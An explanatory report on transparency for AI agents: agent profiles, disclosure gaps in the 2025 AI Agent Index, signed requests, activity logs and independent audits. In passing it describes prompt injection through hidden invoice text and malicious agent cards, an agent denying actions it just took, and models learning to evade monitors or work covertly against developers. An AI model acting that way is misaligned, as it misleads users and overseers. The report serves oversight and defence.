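S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

The letters could stand for the following in the wholesaler's case:

- T is the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4. The invoice agent would be at T3, because it handles the whole task and turns to a person at defined points, such as a payment above 5,000 euros.
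- O is the setting in which it works, here invoices from existing suppliers, paid in euros.
- A⁺ is the set of permitted actions: reading, drafting, editing supplier records and moving money.
- A⁻ is the set of prohibited actions, such as writing to suppliers or changing its own permissions.
- C is the set of controls, including the payment limit and the activity log.

The full Profile adds the evidence, minimum results, the period of validity, and its issuers' signatures. A test can show any part of the claim to be false. For example, if the agent's mailbox password also lets it send messages, the claim about permitted actions is false, even if the agent has never sent one.

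Hsu and colleagues also want companies to set the autonomy tier according to what people actually do. At T2, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that the clerk accepts every payment within a second and never edits one, the agent belongs at T3 regardless of its settings. Many products might have to move up a tier under this rule, given how poorly Anthropic's paid testers checked their prompts.

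The strength of the evidence has its own scale. At Level 1 the company compiles the Profile from documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. A company may have better evidence for some parts than others, so the overall level is the lowest of the four:

overall level = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

A bank whose assessor had checked only the agent's permissions could therefore not advertise the whole Profile as Level 3.

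Each Profile lists the changes that invalidate it. These normally include a new type of work, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of an important control, and a change to the model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour. In one of the draft's examples, a vendor updates the model behind a bank's payments agent. The bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its risk committee can see the suspension the same day. The draft's sample Profiles also expire after a month, even if nothing has changed.

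Expiry is a better safeguard than a date at the top of a card, but somebody has to decide which changes matter, which Hsu and colleagues list as an open question. If the harness changes daily, a company that counts every change would never have a valid Profile, while a lenient one could decide that no release requires new tests. The bank also has to know about the change, and hosted models and tools can change without notice. The monthly expiry limits how long such a change can go undetected.

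An expired Profile doesn't stop the agent either. The draft suggests that the agent's credentials could refer to its Profile, so that a payments system could look up what the agent is allowed to do. If the system refused agents with expired Profiles, companies would have a strong reason to repeat the tests. The proposal is still a design, and Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments.

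### How Staufer and colleagues built the Index

Most developers now publish far less than either design calls for. The best evidence on current practice is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which describes products as they were on 31 December 2025.

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the chat, and handle a range of tasks without detailed instructions. It also had to be publicly available, easy to set up, and show some sign of importance, such as having a developer worth at least a billion dollars. The selection consists of 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 browser agents, and 13 enterprise platforms that companies use to build their own agents.

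Seven of the researchers filled in the fields. Each researcher handled their own set of subjects for all 30 agents to keep the judgments consistent. A second person reviewed every answer. The reviewers disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 answers, and the team settled these by discussion. The team then used GPT-5.2 to look for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand.

The Index is based entirely on public information, including websites, manuals, demonstrations and what is visible in the products themselves. It includes no tests of how agents behave. Even for agents with public code, it draws on the documentation and not the code. The Index therefore measures what developers disclose, so a developer with excellent but undisclosed safeguards could do badly.

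### What developers left out

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. In the rest of the Index, only about 8% of the fields were empty.

| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

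Developers published capability results more often than safety results. They released capability test scores for nine of the 30 agents, but released no results from their own safety tests for 25. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those come with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The enterprise result is worrying because companies connect these agents to customer records and internal systems. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as data security and compliance. These vendors often publish certificates such as ISO 27001, which show that a company manages information security systematically but don't measure how often its agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice. Several vendors also leave the choice of guardrails to the customer. For 7 of the 13 enterprise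 products, vendors described guardrails that customers could set up but no way of isolating the agent from other systems.

Differences between individual developers were even larger. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Kimi OK Computer, Moonshot AI's agent, each had information in only one. Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models, so a developer can be open about its models while disclosing little about its agent's safety.

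Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that could act autonomously: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company might hesitate to stop a malfunctioning invoice agent if that also meant switching off customer service.

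### Four agent-specific cards, or two

Staufer and colleagues give two different counts of agents with their own system cards. In their main findings, they list four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The entries for individual agents explain most of the difference. The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry cites an addendum to a model's system card, and its Claude Code entry cites a section on the misuse of agents in the system card for the Opus 4.5 model. Both documents contain tests relevant to agents, but neither is a separate card for the product. There are therefore two dedicated cards, or four if these two documents are included.

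Even a count of two may be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model and isn't on the AI Agent Index's list of 30 agents. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, is on the list, but the Index's *Gemini CLI* entry refers readers to the cards of the underlying models, including one for computer use. By the strictest count, ChatGPT Agent was the only product among the 30 with its own system card.

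A buyer of Claude Code can learn from the Opus 4.5 system card how the model performed in Anthropic's tests, but has to work out how much of that applies to the coding product.

### Whether open agents document more

Of the 30 agents, 23 were completely closed and 7 had a public harness or framework: Mobile-Agent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Gemini CLI, n8n, Codex and WRITER. The AI Agent Index lists both the code and the model of Mobile-Agent as open, while Codex and Gemini CLI run on closed models.

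The evidence is mixed on whether developers who publish their code also publish more about safety. Codex and Gemini CLI each have two empty safety fields out of eight, far fewer than average. Browser Use has six, although the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry puts it at the highest autonomy level and found no actions that need the user's approval.

Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, but developer size seems to explain these results better than openness does. OpenAI and Google already test their models and can cite the findings, while a small company may have no safety team to write a report. If the small company's code is public, an outsider could still check it for a payment limit, which can't be proved from any field in the Index. A card with little detail is therefore less of a problem when the code is open and someone competent has read it.

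### Whether disclosure is improving

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), described 67 agents as of the end of 2024 and found that developers shared little about how they managed risks. The two editions differ too much for a comparison to show whether disclosure has improved.

The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index covered many more kinds of agent than the 2025 edition, which dropped specialist agents and concentrated on important general-purpose ones. The *Further Details* page for 2024 lists categories for research and robotics, and about half of that edition's agents had come out in the second half of 2024. Removing a dozen university projects that never had a safety policy, for example, would raise the share of agents with a policy even if no developer had published anything new.

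The questions changed as well. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for 2025, the researchers kept only 9 fields unchanged, adapted 16, added 16 new ones and deleted 8. To measure a trend, they would need to ask the same questions about the same agents again, including those that developers had since withdrawn.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies that train models on how much they disclose. In its third edition, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens when people use their models.

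Part of the 18-point drop may come from different questions and different companies, because the 2025 edition had new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The low scores still matter for agents. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and a firm that builds on one of these, such as an accounting-software company, can't tell its customers what the model provider hasn't told it.

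### What an empty field means

An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something didn't exist. An enterprise vendor might give its test reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers also searched only in English and Mandarin, so they could have missed documents in German or Japanese.

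The researchers gave companies a chance to correct the record. Only 23% replied at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 agents. This low response is weak evidence that the missing documents were hard to find. Companies would probably have pointed out more of them if they were easy to find, but the researchers wrote on 12 December and asked for answers by 11 January, when many offices were closed or short of staff.

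One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that there were none to report. Claude Code had all eight fields filled partly because it had an incident to report, a cyber-espionage campaign that had used it. Staufer and colleagues recorded incidents or security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents, so this field accounts for at most 22 of the 135 empty fields. Without it, at least 113 of the remaining 210 fields would be empty, which is still more than half.

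An empty field therefore gives a customer a reason to ask whether the vendor has a private report. If it does, it can share the report, and if it doesn't, the customer has learned something important. Members of the public whose data the agent handles don't have this option, so private evidence is little more use to them than none.

### What a full card can hide

A card can also look complete but contain little information. Four of Claude Code's eight safety fields, including the one for internal test results, only refer to the Opus 4.5 system card. The Index records whether a field has an answer, not how informative the answer is. Microsoft's preview FAQ for its Payables Agent would have counted as disclosing safety tests, even without pass rates.

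Even a card that reports every result covers only the tests the developer ran. An agent might resist all 300 fraudulent invoices in a test set and fail on the next one, because fraudsters can read about the tests and try something else. If the wholesaler compared two agents by counting filled fields, it might choose the better-documented agent even if the other were more secure.

Developers also decide what to report, and they have reasons to leave out bad news. A company that publishes a 2% failure rate may see the number in a headline, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids the comparison. Staufer and colleagues call the result a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but release evidence selectively.

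Perplexity's AI web browser, Comet, carries out tasks with little opportunity for the user to step in. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack it with prompt injection. Perplexity published research on defending browser agents against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, so users couldn't tell how well those defences worked in the product. The research may well be good, and the omission may have an innocent explanation, but Perplexity has published the most detail about work that reflects well on it.

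A developer can report selectively even when every number it publishes is true. If it published only the attack success rate with every safeguard on, the figure would be accurate but would badly mislead a customer who turned some safeguards off.

Some rules in Hsu and colleagues' draft would make this harder. Companies would set the minimum results before running the tests, and an agent that missed any of them couldn't get a Profile, however good its average was. Companies would report each measure separately, not as a single combined score. A Profile would also have to state what its claim doesn't cover, and in the draft's examples this part is longer than the claim.

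The draft's most useful idea for ordinary cards may be to label each answer with its source. The label shows whether the company measured something, read it from the agent's settings, took it from a signed document or relied on a named person's word. It also shows when information is missing. On the invoice agent's card, "any changed bank account needs approval" would be much more credible with "measured" beside it than with "the product manager confirmed this". If the agent's settings don't match the policy, the Profile has to record the conflict. A small accounting-software firm could add such labels to its card in an afternoon, and the wholesaler would know which answers it still had to check.

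## Identification and activity records while the agent is running

Cards describe an agent before it starts work, so they do little to explain a particular action. Suppose someone uses the wholesaler's account on a supplier's website to cancel an order for 40 pallets of cement. It might have been a clerk, the invoice agent or a thief with the password. The supplier can learn from the agent's card that the agent has access to the website, but not whether it cancelled the order, who gave it the task or what it had permission to do.

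*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three measures that could make the use of AI agents more visible. Agent identifiers show other people whether they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. In real-time monitoring, software or a person watches the agent's actions and can step in. Activity logs record those actions for later review. Each measure can reveal more or less information. For example, an identifier could be a plain "AI agent" label, or it could also name the developer and the customer.

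Companies have partly implemented identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for agents. Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code, which examines commands before they run, is a form of real-time monitoring. A company can add monitoring and logs to its own agent without anyone's permission, but identifiers need more cooperation because they are useful only if the websites the agent uses can check them.

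### Signed web requests

Browsers and other programs identify themselves by sending websites a short line of text called a user agent string, but anyone can put any name in it. A website can also check whether a request comes from an internet address that the agent's operator has published, but this doesn't work for an agent that runs on the user's own computer.

A digital signature is a stronger check. RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, defines HTTP Message Signatures, which let a program sign a web request. Suppose the accounting-software firm runs the invoice agent on its own servers, and the agent needs an invoice from the supplier's website:

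1. The firm creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the invoice, the firm's software lists the parts of the request it wants to protect, such as the type of request, the name of the supplier's website, the page and the time. It signs this list with the secret key.
3. The software sends the request with two extra lines. One names the protected parts and the key, and the other contains the signature.
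4. The supplier's website fetches the public key, rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a protected part on the way, the check fails.

A successful check shows that the request came from someone who holds the firm's secret key. The supplier still has to decide whether to trust the firm, since a fraudster can also set up a website and publish a key.

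RFC 9421 lets whoever applies it choose which parts of a request the signature covers. If the firm signed only the website's name and the time, an attacker who got hold of one request could attach its signature to another, such as a cancellation, until the signature expired. For anything important, the supplier should require a signature that also covers the page and the contents of the request, and should refuse any signature it has already received.

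A supplier can't tell from a signed cancellation whether the wholesaler wanted to cancel the order. If a hidden instruction in an invoice had caused the wholesaler's agent to cancel it, the wholesaler's software would still have signed the request. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends two further checks. The service receiving the request should confirm that the customer's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired. It should also apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the customer to confirm again before anything irreversible. The customer then gets a receipt and can challenge the result.

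### Agent cards in the A2A protocol

The supplier might also have an agent. Under the A2A protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, the supplier would publish an agent card, a file kept at a standard place on its website. The card lists the agent's name, operator, web address and version, the tasks it offers, and how other agents must log in. The invoice agent's harness could read the card to find out whether the supplier's agent can resend a missing invoice and which credentials it needs to make the request.

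The supplier can sign the card so that others can detect tampering, but A2A doesn't require it. The supplier writes the card, and nobody has to check whether the agent can do what the card lists. If the harness passes the card's descriptions to the model, a malicious card can carry a prompt injection. The card is normally a public file that is the same for every visitor, so it contains nothing about the wholesaler's order or who may cancel it.

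### Proof of permission

Many companies let an agent log in as a person, so websites treat the agent as that person. Loosemore warns that a valid login is evidence of who controls the account, not that a human took the action. Ordinary bot detection doesn't solve this. In comments to NIST summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, pointed out that such systems are mainly meant to block automation. They weren't designed to recognise an agent that a customer has sent.

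OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without their password, is a better starting point. The clerk logs in to the supplier's website once and approves a token, a digital pass that lists what the agent may do and until when. If the token only covers reading invoices until the end of the year, the website will refuse a cancellation request. An extension to OAuth can name both the person and the program acting for them, so the supplier's records would show the clerk and the invoice agent separately.

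Someone still has to translate the clerk's instructions into limits that the supplier's website can enforce, which Loosemore considers the new problem. "Sort out this supplier's invoices" might include disputing a charge, but probably not cancelling the cement order. If the website offers only a single broad "manage orders" permission, the token will allow both. Loosemore thinks early schemes for payments suggest that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but doesn't know whether the same approach will suit benefits or housing.

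Permission becomes harder to trace when the invoice agent passes a job to a second agent, which calls a third. The third agent's operator needs to know that the original permission covers the job and that neither of the first two agents has widened it. According to the software company WorkOS, NIST regards how to handle such chains as an open question.

NIST began its work on this in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST is considering OAuth among other standards, but the project doesn't aim to manage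 outside agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. It could therefore help the wholesaler control its own agents sooner than it helps the supplier deal with agents from unknown parties.

On 27 October NIST followed the concept paper with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in a series on its blog. The tenets are guidance for people who design these systems, not yet a standard that the supplier could write into a contract. The systems in use are further behind. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that people expect more detailed control from identity systems than the installed ones provide. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital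 IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few developers documented how their agents identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that developers had published both a stable identifier and the internet addresses the agent uses for 7 of the 30 agents in their Index. Only one agent, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 agents, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Some of the 21 may still tell people, and on an enterprise platform the customer may decide whether the agent does.

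An agent needs different methods to identify itself to people and to websites. Suppose the invoice agent emails the supplier's accounts department from the clerk's address to dispute a charge. The employee who reads the email can't check a web signature, and might reply with a question that only a human should answer. A line at the bottom would be enough: "Sent by an AI agent for the accounts department. To reach a person, call this number." The wholesaler can add this line whether or not the law requires it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that identifiers also show which developer is accountable, so that people know where to complain.

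A notice that a message comes from an AI agent protects recipients only if the sender is honest. A fraudster will leave it out, so recipients shouldn't take its absence as evidence that a human wrote the message. Honest developers also have a reason to leave it out, because websites can block agents that identify themselves.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are fighting in court over this issue. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). If a user asks the assistant to buy a kettle on Amazon, the request reaches Amazon from the user's own computer and account.

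Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, which the company says is necessary to protect customers. Its complaint, filed in November 2025 and quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, accuses Perplexity of deliberately setting up Comet not to identify itself. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours, and Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

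Perplexity argues that its users are entitled to choose their own assistant. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports the company's statement that passwords stay on the user's computer and quotes it calling Amazon's legal threats "bullying". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to suppress a product that undermines its advertising. In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Comet does much more than display pages and that Perplexity had compared it to an efficient human shopper.

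Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells advertising to human shoppers and has its own shopping assistants, while Perplexity benefits if shops can't block its agent.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order never took effect because of stays during the appeal. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order.

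Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The federal anti-hacking law applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. The digital rights group EFF had argued the same in a brief. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since part of it was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

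The ruling concerns only Amazon's chances of winning under two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian. The judges left open claims based on contracts or other laws, and they didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's customers, whom Amazon might now be able to sue instead.

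On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the complaint, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

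Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, so a large shop can sometimes detect an undeclared agent, though a small supplier may not have the staff to try.

The August ruling may also give developers a reason to prefer agents that are harder for websites to identify. Cooley advises developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't go through the user's computer. But agents that run on the developer's servers are the easiest to sign for, because the secret key stays in one place. If Perplexity put a signing key in every copy of Comet, somebody could extract it and sign whatever they liked.

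Amazon has a fair point that a shop should know when software is using a customer's account. But a shop that turns away every agent that identifies itself gives developers a reason to disguise their agents. More developers would identify their agents if websites gave those agents some access, such as permission to search and compare products, and asked the customer to confirm each purchase.

### What to record in an activity log

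The wholesaler also needs its own record of what the agent did. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that runs under an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which gives a clear account of what happened.

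Agents should be easier to investigate than people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail, which no clerk would do. For one payment by the invoice agent, a useful log would contain something like this:

| Record | Entry for the payment | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Task and permission | The clerk's instruction, the agent's own account name and the limits then in force | What the wholesaler asked for and allowed |
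| Inputs | The PDF, the text extracted from it and any stored memory the model received | Whether the invoice contained a hidden instruction |
| Tool calls | Each request with its exact values, time and result, including refused requests | Which bank account the agent changed, and when |
| Approvals | What the clerk saw on screen, the decision and how long it took | Whether the clerk could have noticed the new account number |
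| Versions | Model, host, harness, system prompt and tools | Whether earlier tests covered this version of the agent |

The log needs to include the extracted text as well as the PDF, because an investigator who looks only at the document won't see white text on a white page. The version entries are accurate only if the suppliers' information is. If a host has substituted another model without saying so, the log will list the wrong one.

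The harness, not the model, should write the log. Huyut found that an agent often denied an action it had just carried out, so the model's account isn't reliable evidence. The log should also record the clerk's instruction separately from the agent's actions. Otherwise, an investigator might think the clerk had requested an account change that the agent decided to make.

### Protecting the log

A thief who takes over the agent will want to delete the evidence, so the agent's account should be able to add entries but not change or remove them. The wholesaler can also link the entries with hashes. The harness calculates the hash of each entry from its contents and the previous hash:

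hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Here H is the program that calculates the hash. If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A thief who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the wholesaler should regularly send the latest hash to somebody else, such as its auditor. The auditor can then detect any change to earlier entries without reading the invoices.

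Hashes show that nobody has changed the entries, but not that they were complete or correct to begin with. If the agent can also pay through the bank without using the harness, those payments won't appear in the log. The wholesaler can catch them by comparing the log with its bank statements every month.

### Who may read the log and how long to keep it

A detailed log also holds a lot of private information, such as suppliers' bank details, private emails and perhaps passwords that the agent used. The harness should remove any passwords before saving an entry. The approval times in the table show how carefully the clerk works, which is useful for judging the safeguard, but they could easily be used to monitor the clerk. The wholesaler should decide who may see these times, and for what purpose, before it starts recording them.

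Different readers need different parts of the log. The clerk needs the history of their own tasks. The security team needs the tool calls, and should open the documents only when something looks wrong. The accounting-software firm can usually fix a fault using version numbers and error messages, without seeing the invoices. The supplier needs only a receipt for actions on its own website. Chan and colleagues also discuss the concentration of power. If every customer sent full logs to the same model provider, that provider would learn a great deal about other firms' business.

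Deleting entries after a set period is a common way to protect privacy, and *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists it among several privacy measures. The right period depends on how long problems take to appear. Mavračić's example bank keeps its logs for 90 days, which would be too short for the wholesaler if a supplier with 60-day payment terms waited another month or so before asking about a missing payment.

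The wholesaler could delete the sensitive parts sooner than the rest. It might keep the extracted text and the model's full input for six months, and the tool calls, approvals and version numbers for two years. It could also keep a hash of each deleted text, so that anyone could check whether a copy found later matched the original. Hashes protect short items such as account numbers poorly, because someone can hash every likely number until one matches.

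Outside researchers can avoid some of these privacy problems by giving an agent invented tasks. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* notes that they have done this to protect users. But invented invoices won't show how often the wholesaler's clerk approves a changed bank account when busy. To learn that, an auditor needs access to at least some of the real records.

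## Independent audits and the access they need

The accounting-software firm wrote the invoice agent's card, chose the 300 test invoices and counted the six that got past the safeguards. The wholesaler can't check those numbers because it has no security testers and no spare copy of the agent to experiment on. An independent auditor could repeat the firm's tests and then try attacks the firm left out, such as an invoice that splits one hidden instruction across three attachments. Insurers and suppliers could use the results too, since they can't test the agent themselves.

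Staufer and colleagues found no public information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents in their Index, though some of the vendors may have private reports.

*We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that developers can't give outsiders good reason to trust their safety assessments, however thorough, because the evidence is private. An auditor can examine that evidence on outsiders' behalf.

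An auditor can also show that a published statement leaves out something important. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two and stated that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A vendor could leave out similar information on an agent's card by writing "fewer than 3% of attacks succeed" when its own estimate is 2.9%.

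Reviewers sometimes find the evidence too weak. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier section of Anthropic's risk reporting and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing (METR, 2026).

### What auditors can learn at each level of access

An auditor with black-box access can send a system inputs and see its outputs, much as a customer can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called this the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access lets the auditor test the system itself instead of relying on a description of it, and the tests are easy to repeat.

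*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system and see its outputs. With that alone, they can't study the system's parts separately and may wrongly generalize from a run of good answers. White-box access, to the weights and internal calculations, lets them try stronger attacks and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as training methods, code and the developer's own test results.

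For an agent, it helps to treat logs, prompts and configuration as a separate level, because they show how the harness works in practice.

| Access | A question the auditor can answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the product | Does the agent change a bank account when a test invoice contains a hidden instruction? | Did the software block the attack, or did the model happen to ignore it? |
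| Logs, prompts and configuration | Is the payment limit a software setting or only a line in the prompt? | Does the model have a weakness that no logged attack has reached? |
| Weights and internals | Does fine-tuning on invoices make the model easier to deceive? | Did the firm find this weakness last spring and release the agent anyway? |
| Staff and internal records | Which test results did the firm leave off the card? | Has the wholesaler since connected its payroll files? |

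Developers combine these levels of access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR could use the final model and a version that OpenAI called "railfree", and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its coding harness and written answers to questions, but the listed access did not include the model's weights. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

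An auditor who can interview employees but has no logs must rely on what those employees remember. Interviews are also useful when the auditor has logs, because the auditor may not otherwise know that some logs are missing.

Giving auditors more access also increases the risk of leaking model weights or the suppliers' bank details in the wholesaler's logs. An auditor who is only checking whether the payment limit works doesn't need the weights, and can download them anyway if the model provider has published them.

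### Grading an audit

A vendor can use the word "audit" for anything from an afternoon with the product to months of inspection. Several groups have therefore proposed grades that show how thorough an audit was. Two such proposals for agents are Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate and the evidence levels in Hsu and colleagues' draft.

AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), had 47 co-authors, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The framework defines four AI Assurance Levels for the leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. The highest level calls for continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

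These levels measure how much confidence a reader can have in the findings, not how safe the agent is, so an agent could do very badly in an audit at the highest level. A customer who sees only the level in a brochure should ask for the findings.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard that covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Rules like these may be more useful to a small vendor than AVERI's upper levels. The accounting-software firm could afford two weeks of testing by a competent outsider, but continuous inspection would probably cost more than the product earns.

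### Auditors inside the AI companies

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but until recently outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do embedded evaluations itself, but a test of the final model can't show what happened months earlier.

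On 14 October 2026, METR published proposals for investigating these earlier stages. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* summarises the alignment proposal, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour.

The question about training is important because a low number of recorded incidents is ambiguous. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Either would reduce the number of recorded incidents. An auditor could try to tell which happened by comparing copies of the model from before and after the penalties and searching for cheating the monitor missed. A companion proposal covers control, meaning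 whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

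METR's first major study under this arrangement looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

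OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI offers them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training.

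Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion, by assessing four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

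METR intends to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR would set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal calculations, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. An employee who finds a strange entry in a training log can often follow it into another team's records, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask permission and explain why.

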